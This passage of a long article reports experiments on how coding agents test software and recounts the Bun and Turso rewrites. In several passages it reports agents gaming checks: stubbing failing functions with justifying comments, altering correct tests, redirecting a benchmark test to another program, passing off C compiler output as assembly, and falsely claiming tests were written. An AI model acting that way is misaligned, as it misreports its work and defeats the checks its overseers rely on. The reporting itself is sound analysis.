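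Agents made a similar mistake with a feature that splits the data into four streams. Many tested it with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up the streams would still pass.

Many agents also introduced a bug by writing `|` instead of the last plus sign in the formula `byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00`. Here `<< 8` multiplies a number by 256, `0x7F00` is 32,512, and `|` combines two numbers by putting a 1 in each bit position where either has a 1. If `byte1` is 0 and `byte2` is 1, the right answer is 256 + 32,512 = 32,768, but the faulty version gives 32,512, because that number already has a 1 in the position for 256. If `byte2` is 0, both versions give the same answer, so a test that used only that value would miss the bug. Some agents used a solver to prove facts about the calculation but then put the wrong symbol in the program.

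### Using a technique in name only

Agents usually did something like the technique in their instructions, but left out the part that makes it useful. With Verus, which can prove that code matches a specification, they proved abstract facts about Zstd and didn't apply the tool to the code they had written. One proof assumed that *a*, *b* and *c* were each between zero and a limit, then concluded the same thing with the variables in a different order, so it established nothing about the program. Luu ranked Verus last, although its xhigh results were close to average because those agents also wrote many ordinary tests.

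Agents with Kani were the most likely to check the actual program, but still did so only occasionally. In one run out of 160, Kani found a serious bug and the agent fixed it.

All the agents told to use QuickCheck did so, but in 63 of 160 runs they checked only one property. Their inputs were also so random that they mostly tested whether the program rejects bad data. An ordinary block of Zstd data starts with four fixed bytes, which only about one random input in four billion would match. Agents told to fuzz had the same problem. They generated random inputs with the structure of real Zstd data in only 10 of 160 runs, and five of those runs found real bugs. The sample is small, but it suggests that the technique works when agents use it properly.

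Differential testing had the third-worst result. In 135 of 160 runs, agents did something that could be called differential testing, but none wrote two full implementations to compare. When they wrote part of the program twice, they tended to write the same thing both times, including the bug.

Luu has also seen the technique work. He and Pedro Oliveira had each used AI, in very different ways, to make a computer version of the board game Guards of Atlantis 2. Luu says they found roughly 10 bugs in each version by comparing the two.

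### More tests, worse tests

With the TDD instruction, agents wrote about twice as many tests as with the default. In 67 of 160 runs, they had a failing test before they had written much of the program, which never happened with the default. But they were more likely to avoid the hard cases, for example by testing with four identical streams.

Yossi Kreinin, who commented on a draft, suggested that it's harder to test the difficult cases before writing the code, because the programmer doesn't yet know what will be difficult. Luu had expected TDD to make agents fit their code too closely to the tests. He isn't sure either explanation is right, since agents using Verus wrote the same kind of poor tests without TDD.

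The result goes against common advice. Willison, for example, told an agent to build a program from a specification using "red/green TDD", which means writing the failing test first, and to test it by hand now and then. Luu's experiment suggests that the number of tests is a poor sign of quality. Asking for tests in Rust's built-in framework also doubled their number at medium effort without improving correctness. The experiment doesn't show that Willison's approach was a mistake for him, since he had a different task and could look at the results.

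### Skills and supervision

The three published skills didn't help either. The skill for Hegel loads more than 20,000 tokens. It raised the cost by 26 percent at medium effort and 41 percent at xhigh without making the programs more correct. Agents opened the Trail of Bits skill in only 108 of 160 runs. That skill recommends proptest but requires approval before an agent adds a library, and nobody was there to approve it.

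ECC is a collection of skills with 250,000 stars on GitHub, and its testing skill scored almost as well as the default. But when Luu looked at individual runs, he found that seven agents never opened the skill and nine read it late and mostly ignored it. All 16 wrote perfect programs. Without those runs, the skill scored below average. Agents may have skipped it more often when the work was going well, so this doesn't prove that reading it did harm, but it does show that a total score can be misleading even with 160 runs.

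Luu's own skill took him about two minutes to write and got the highest score. It asks agents to list likely mistakes before they start, and to choose tests in which each mistake would give a different result, preferably with asymmetric inputs. It also asks them to check risky parts again in a fresh context, without looking at the code, though they almost never did. Luu thinks the published skills read like tutorials for people, and that correcting a model's existing habits works better. That is plausible, but the 30 scores were similar, so luck may explain much of his skill's lead.

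The evidence for proptest is slightly better. Luu told one group of agents to use it and another to use property-based testing with any library they chose. Every agent in the second group chose proptest, and both groups finished near the top. When proptest finds an input that breaks the program, it looks for a simpler one that also breaks it, which sometimes helped the agents.

In Luu's experience, agents test much better if a person sets up a sensible structure for the tests, checks what the agents do with it, and adds a few sentences of instruction. The programmer Jamie Brandon told him that agents on one project kept claiming to have written a certain kind of test when they hadn't. On another project, Brandon got reasonable tests by moving them to a separate crate and telling the agents to keep them there and not to change the program's public interface. The experiment deliberately left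 out this kind of correction.

Luu prefers randomized tests because of his years at Centaur, a processor company. About 1,000 machines there generated and ran tests around the clock for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Luu says the company wrote almost no tests by hand and shipped less than one significant user-visible bug a year.

Agents can also find many bugs with tools that experts have built for them. *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) reports that Datadog found 535 previously unknown bugs in 26 systems with its new property-based testing library for agents. That is the company's count for its own tool, and it doesn't show how many bugs agents would have found without the library. The work also took a lot of human attention. Keles filed more than 500 bug reports in about a month and personally checked as many as possible. Keles also wondered whether bugs that billions of people had never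 run into were very important.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Luu, in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, describes what happened when he repeated the Zstd experiment:

| Model and effort | Cost per run | Passed every test | Cost per correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
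| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | $3.50 | 63% | $5.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | $5.50 | 77% | $7.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | $1 | Over 99% | About $1 |

The last column is the cost per run divided by the success rate. For Sol, it understates the real cost because someone also has to find out which programs are correct.

Astra also used the techniques better. When fuzzing, it generated structured inputs that reached deep into the program and found serious bugs. But almost every program was correct regardless of the instruction, so Luu could no longer use Zstd to tell whether better testing made a difference.

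Luu therefore moved to harder tasks. One was IMAP, the protocol that email programs use to read messages on a server. It had been too hard for Sol, which in 40 runs per instruction misused the techniques in much the same way as with Zstd. Luu ran Astra 80 times per instruction. The default again did well, and some techniques produced somewhat more correct programs at a higher cost.

The other task was Pandoc, a program that converts documents between many formats. Luu ran each version only 25 times, because even that cost about $90,000 at list prices. The agents worked for about 14 turns on average, and no version reached a perfect score on the hidden tests. This time many of the techniques beat the default, though TDD did poorly again. With the property-based libraries, agents wrote tests that checked useful things, and differential testing made them examine the program's rules more closely.

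These results are less certain than the ones for Zstd. Luu compared every technique with the same 25 default runs, so if those were unlucky, all the techniques would look better than they are. He thinks he would need at least 100 times as many runs to answer his remaining questions. He also can't explain why TDD did poorly when another instruction that produced many small tests did not.

So the finding that agents use testing techniques in name only is true of Sol, but much less so of Astra. Even Astra's version of Pandoc still had faults after 14 turns, though, and only hidden tests revealed some of them. In an earlier Pandoc experiment, several of Sol's programs passed every visible test with code too brittle to be useful. Luu then told the agents that he would also score them on hidden tests. After one turn, none had a perfect score on the visible tests, but their hidden scores were much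 higher. pgrust's agents could see the Postgres regression suite while they worked, so its makers' comparisons on other inputs are more valuable than another perfect score on the suite.

Zstd and IMAP also have detailed specifications, which many projects lack. Luu gave Sol the rules of Guards of Atlantis 2. Players have to take some of these rules literally but must not take others that way. The agents scored about zero. Earlier models that he had supervised on the same game sometimes "fixed" a correct test to match their misunderstanding of a rule.

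Astra can go wrong in a similar way when nobody has decided what it should build. Ronacher (2026), in *Astra for Coding*, asked it for a version of Python with different rules for variables and a new way of running tasks side by side, and let it organize the work itself. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, it had produced nothing of value. This was one weekend experiment with a loosely defined goal, and it might have gone better with a more detailed design.

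All of Luu's testing experiments used OpenAI's models. He notes that Claude and Codex respond to different styles of instruction, so the ranking could differ for Claude, which wrote most of pgrust-fabled.

### Does Rust suit coding agents?

Malis chose Rust because its compiler catches many mistakes before the program runs. Before Luu compared testing techniques, he compared programming languages, using the same Zstd specification and an earlier version of the Pandoc task. Sol wrote a Zstd decoder in each language, with 40 runs at medium effort and 40 at ultra. Most of the Pandoc runs at ultra took more than 12 hours.

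Luu wanted to check a popular claim that agents need fewer tokens in dynamic languages, which check data types while a program runs, than in static ones such as Rust, which check them beforehand. One widely cited comparison found a 2.6-fold difference, but on problems that took only about a hundred tokens to solve. Luu was 95 percent confident that the claim wouldn't hold for larger programs, and it didn't. Dynamic languages did a little better on Zstd at medium effort, but the results were mixed at ultra, and Pandoc showed no strong pattern. He also guessed, with 60 percent confidence, that static languages would do somewhat better at ultra, and he counts that guess as wrong.

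Programs in popular languages tended to be cheaper to produce and more often correct, perhaps because the models had seen more code in those languages, but the correlation was only weak to moderate. Many failures had little to do with a language's general merits. In Clojure, 36 of the 40 medium programs failed tests because the agents had converted bytes in a way that causes an error for values above 127. In Rust, agents wasted time by repeatedly running the build tool with the wrong arguments, though they fixed the mistake quickly each time.

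Another benchmark, by the programmer Endoh, had suggested that Rust might be too difficult for agents. Luu found that the Rust programs failed because one of the tests tried to run a program from a location where none existed. An agent working in Go then put a link to its own program there, so for every language tested later, that test ran the Go program instead of the one being tested. When Luu scored the Rust programs correctly, they all passed.

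Luu's own comparison also had faults. Agents had set it up, and he had them fix more than 100. In the assembly category, for example, agents had written their programs in C and submitted the compiler's output. He expects more faults remain, so small differences between languages mean little.

The evidence on memory errors is stronger. A brief check of the C and C++ decoders for Zstd found none, but a similar check of the much larger Pandoc programs found them in every C program and all but one of the C++ programs. An incomplete table in a document could make one program read memory outside the table. Luu thinks finding and fixing these errors would have made the C and C++ versions cost much more than the Rust version. This supports Malis's choice of Rust for a program as large as Postgres, at least for memory errors. But all the Zstd programs in the testing experiment were in Rust, and the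 Rust compiler accepted both the reversed bit order and the misplaced `|`.

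## Two other rewrites: Bun and Turso

Memory errors were also why Jarred Sumner ported Bun to Rust in May 2026. Malis later took his file-by-file method from that port. Bun is a runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner began it in 2021 in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Bun is downloaded over 22 million times a month.

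JavaScript frees memory automatically and Zig doesn't, so Bun's developers had to keep track of which side was responsible for each piece of data. When they got it wrong, Bun crashed or slowly used up memory. In Zig, programmers have to write the cleanup instruction everywhere it's needed, while Rust can run it automatically once nothing uses the data. Sumner considered stricter coding rules for the Zig version but didn't want to depend on reviewers to enforce them. He thought a rewrite by hand would take three engineers a year, with no time for bug fixes. He decided to spend a week testing whether Claude could do it.

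### Rules first, then code

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Before Claude translated any of it, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's recurring Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out how long the data in every field of every record in the program had to stay in memory, and listed the answers in a second file. Other agents reviewed both files, and Sumner read them too.

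These files let an agent porting Bun look up how to translate a type instead of choosing for itself, as agents later did with `Relation` in pgrust-idiomatic.

Sumner then ran about 50 dynamic workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 agents at once. They went through these stages:

1. Translate three files as a trial.
2. Translate the rest, turning each Zig file into one Rust file. Two agents reviewed each file and another made corrections.
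3. Fix about 16,000 compiler errors, one crate at a time.
4. Get Bun's main commands to run.
5. Fix failing tests until the whole suite passed on six platforms.

The reviewers saw only the new code, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the code asked a C library to close a connection and then freed the connection's memory. The library closed the connection slightly later, so it would have used memory that had already been freed. The Rust compiler had accepted the code, but a reviewer caught the bug.

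When the agents misbehaved, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Some agents had run commands that undid other agents' work. Others, told to make the crates compile, had replaced functions containing errors with empty ones and written long comments to justify it. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped doing this within a few hours.

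Sumner also dealt with circular dependencies differently from Malis. Zig had compiled all of Bun as one unit, but he wanted about 100 crates. One workflow decided where to put the code that caused the cycles, and another moved it. The compiler could then check calls between crates, and it reported thousands of errors while the agents were still working. In pgrust-idiomatic, seams had hidden this kind of error until the end.

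Sumner put off cleaning up the code. The new code looks like Zig written in Rust, so the team could still navigate it. In July, about 4 percent of it was in unsafe blocks, mostly single lines that deal with C or C++ libraries. Bun lost no speed, unlike pgrust-fabled, which Malis had wanted in idiomatic Rust from the start.

Sumner merged the port on May 14, after 6,778 commits that added about a million lines. The tokens would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. A commenter in the Zig forum thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* fairly objects that this isn't the price of a finished rewrite, because a traditional one would have ended with idiomatic Rust. The figure also leaves out Sumner's time and the work after the merge.

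### Nineteen regressions

Bun's tests are in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, so the same tests worked for both the original and the port. They make over a million checks on each platform, and according to Sumner, the agents didn't delete or skip any. Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed.

Most of them came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. This is a simplified version of one:

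```
Zig:   assert(insert_file() == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_file() == expected)
```

Both lines insert a file into a list and check the result. Zig always runs the part in parentheses, but Rust removes the whole line from release builds, including the call that inserts the file. As a result, a feature that updates a web page while a programmer edits it worked in debug builds but sometimes broke in the release builds that users got. A reviewer could easily mistake the two lines for an exact match.

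Another regression came from a temporary value that nobody replaced. The Zig code reserved space for long file names in blocks of 2,048, but the port used blocks of 64. This cut the number of names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some projects.

### Bun since the port

Anthropic has used the Rust version of Bun in its coding agent, Claude Code, since June 17. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10 percent faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed the change. In July, Willison checked that Claude Code was using the Rust version by searching its program file, where he found the names of 563 Rust source files.

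The database company Prisma tested the new version on two problems from the old one. One was a memory leak, and the other affected programs that Prisma had suspended while they were idle. Prisma says that when these programs resumed, Bun still treated their dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever. The Rust version passed both tests, and Prisma launched a public beta on it. The second problem sounds like a logic error, which Rust's memory rules wouldn't prevent, so some other change probably fixed it.

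The stable release took much longer than the port. Sumner announced it for July 7, then postponed it repeatedly. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen complains of false promises and counts more than 5,000 open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a decision). In one month, a bot made 15,800 commits and Sumner made 790. Piirainen, who had moved all his development to Bun, thinks the team should have put the same AI effort into the Zig code.

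Version 1.4 came out on August 20. Bun (2026) reports over 2,900 fixed issues since version 1.3, and 13 to 48 percent less memory for web servers under load. The team had also changed how Bun allocates memory and when it looks for memory to free, so these figures don't measure the effect of Rust. Version 1.4.1 broke programs that used Elysia, a popular web framework. Bun fixed this and two rare crashes in 1.4.2.

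Since then, at least one company has come to rely more on Bun. Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for other companies, removed Node.js, Bun's older rival, from its Bun service on October 30. Allam writes that both the customers' code and Trigger.dev's own code now run on Bun 1.4.4 (*The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, 2026).

That version also fixed a security flaw in Brotli, a decompression library that Bun shares with Node.js and many other programs. According to The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python and Other* (2026), researchers had used the flaw to run their own code on one build of Node.js. Rewriting Bun's own code in Rust did not protect it from errors in the C libraries it still includes.

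### Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley, Zig's creator, published a reply the day after Sumner's retrospective. Both have a stake, since Kelley leads the language that Bun abandoned and Sumner works for the company that sells Claude.

Sumner and Kelley agree that a speed gain of 2 to 5 percent came from link-time optimization, but they disagree about whether Bun needed Rust to get it. Link-time optimization lets a compiler improve code across the boundaries between files and even languages, for example by copying a short C++ function into the Rust code that calls it. Kelley (2026) replies in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Zig has supported this for as long as Bun has existed. Zig used to turn it on by default, until its developers ran into too many bugs in LLVM, which Rust also uses. Building the last Zig version of Bun with link-time optimization and repeating the benchmarks could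 settle the question, but neither post includes that test.

The other factual dispute is about fuzzing. Sumner writes that before the port, the team was fuzzing Bun's functions around the clock with a tool called Fuzzilli. Kelley says Bun's developers had told him on calls that they weren't fuzzing anything. Both may be right, but about different times. The team added support for Fuzzilli in November 2025, shortly before Anthropic bought Bun, and Kelley says they stopped coming to the monthly calls after the purchase. If both are right, the fuzzing covered only the last few months of the Zig version. After the port, the team also began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, which had led to around 15 proposed fixes by July.

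Kelley's best argument is that tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig code shouldn't be trusted to check a million lines of Rust that, he says, nobody had reviewed. Sumner did read a lot of the code, and agents reviewed all of it, but no person could have read a million lines in 11 days. The port was easier to test, though, because the tests only had to show that Bun still did what it had done before, old bugs included. The 19 regressions show that the tests didn't fully establish this.

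Kelley also disputes that Rust made Bun smaller. Sumner attributes much of the old size to overuse of a Zig feature that runs code during compilation. Kelley says Zig's developers had warned the Bun team about this for years. Much of the later reduction came from changes to linking and to a library. Kelley points out that Sumner gives no compile times. Zig's own compiler, at about 600,000 lines, takes 16 seconds to build from scratch and 90 milliseconds after an edit. Slow builds also hold up agents, as Malis found with Rust.

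There is only indirect evidence on the main question, whether the same effort would have fixed the Zig version. The old version leaked about 3 MB each time a program used Bun to bundle its files. After 2,000 rounds it was using 6.7 GB, while the Rust version was using 0.6 GB. The team had tried to fix the leak in Zig but hadn't felt confident enough to merge the change. That doesn't show that nobody could have fixed it in Zig, and Kelley names the database company TigerBeetle as a team that got rid of its bugs by putting in the time.

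### Turso's Postgres on a SQLite engine

Turso is a company that has rewritten SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs and keeps its data in a single file. In July 2026, the company announced a database compatible with Postgres. Turso's *We're building Postgres in Rust. Using the LLVM of databases* describes a new design that keeps little of the original Postgres design.

SQLite turns each query into a short program in its own instruction language, called bytecode, and then runs that program. Turso does the same. For `SELECT name FROM users WHERE age > 30`, the bytecode looks roughly like this:

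```
1  OpenRead    open the users table
2  Rewind      go to the first row, or to 8 if there is none
3  Column      read age
4  Le          if it is 30 or less, go to 7
5  Column      read name
6  ResultRow   return it
7  Next        go to the next row and back to 3, if there is one
8  Halt
```

None of these instructions depends on whether the user wrote the query for SQLite or Postgres, so Turso's developers added a second parser that reads Postgres's version of SQL. They compile its output to the same bytecode, and add new instructions when Postgres can do something the existing ones can't express. Earlier projects translated Postgres queries into SQLite queries, which was awkward because the two databases differ much more in the SQL they accept than in the basic operations they perform. To show how general the bytecode is, the developers also compiled the game Doom to it.

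The new database won't need a process for each connection, and it can run in a browser or keep everything in one file. Its materialized views, which are stored query results, update automatically, while Postgres users have to refresh theirs. Turso wants most applications to run unchanged but isn't aiming for full compatibility, so it isn't sure it will offer manually refreshed views, and it doesn't have to pass the planner tests that stopped pgrust-og.

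Turso doesn't say how much of its code AI has written. It welcomes good AI contributions, but its developers review the code closely and insist on understanding the design. They don't think the tools are good enough yet to skip these steps for a database, and they accept that they will be slower than someone who runs Fable around the clock. Malis made nearly the opposite choice when he stopped reading most of pgrust's code.

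Turso's developers test with fuzzing, formal methods, comparisons with a reference database, Antithesis, and a simulator that can repeat a run exactly. They list these methods for Turso as a whole and give no results for the Postgres part, not even a score on the regression suite. They plan to use Postgres's tests, which are public. They had less to work with when they copied SQLite, because its best-known test suite is proprietary. Feng notes that SQLite's developers say their test code is about 600 times the size of the database's own code.

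In July, users could build the program from source, but Turso called it "a foundation, not a finished product". It didn't have PL/pgSQL, and it could load some Postgres extensions only in an experimental sandbox that slowed them down. The company hoped to support a useful part of Postgres within a couple of months but thought supporting every feature might take much longer.

### Does it matter who owns the original?

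| | pgrust | Bun | Turso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who develops the original | Postgres's developers | The team that ported it | Postgres's developers |
| Existing users and release process | None | Bun's own | Turso's own, but not Postgres's |
| Original design | Copied, then partly replaced | Kept | Mostly replaced |

Feng calls Bun the "control group" for pgrust. Both projects used Claude to port a large program in about two weeks and checked the result with the original's tests, but only Bun ended up in production. Feng considers ownership the decisive difference. Bun's developers ported their own program to another language and kept their users, release process and responsibility for fixing it. pgrust's makers got Postgres's code without any of these.

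Events since July mostly support this. Anthropic could put the new Bun into Claude Code within five weeks because it owned both. Prisma already had failures to test it on. Other users got the Rust version through an ordinary upgrade, and when an upgrade broke Elysia, the Bun team released a fix. To move to pgrust, however, a company has to decide to replace a good database.

But one of Feng's own examples suggests that a company can win customers' trust without owning the original. Feng attributes the success of Aurora, Amazon's Postgres-compatible database, to Amazon's backing, though Amazon doesn't own Postgres. Aurora's customers needed a company they trusted to support the product for years, and an outsider can become one, though slowly. Feng's other example is Cloudberry, which former developers of the Postgres-based database Greenplum started in 2022. It had to earn trust under its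 new name even though it shared code and developers with Greenplum.

Bun's developers have also ported programs that weren't theirs. Bun began as a line-by-line port of part of esbuild, another developer's tool, from Go to Zig. In October they added a type checker, which finds mistakes in TypeScript programs before they run. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) describes it as a port of Microsoft's type checker and says it passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests and runs at least three times as fast. It is too new to have much of a record, but Bun's existing users gave it an audience from the first day.

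Owners who rewrite their project can also leave behind people who preferred the old version. A week after Sumner's retrospective, a developer called solenopsys announced *Cruller* (2026), a fork of the last Zig version of Bun that keeps only what a finished JavaScript server needs. The announcement doesn't mention any users, so for now Cruller fits Feng's view that a fork starts at a disadvantage.

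Two projects are too few to isolate the effect of ownership. Sumner had a pre-release version of Fable for much of the port and used dynamic workflows two weeks before Anthropic released them, whereas Malis lost access to Fable after 50,000 lines. The programs also carry different risks. If Bun crashes, a company can usually restart it or go back to the previous version. A database that has been damaging records for a month is much harder to repair, so companies would have reason to wait longer before trusting a rewritten Postgres, even if Postgres's own developers had made it.
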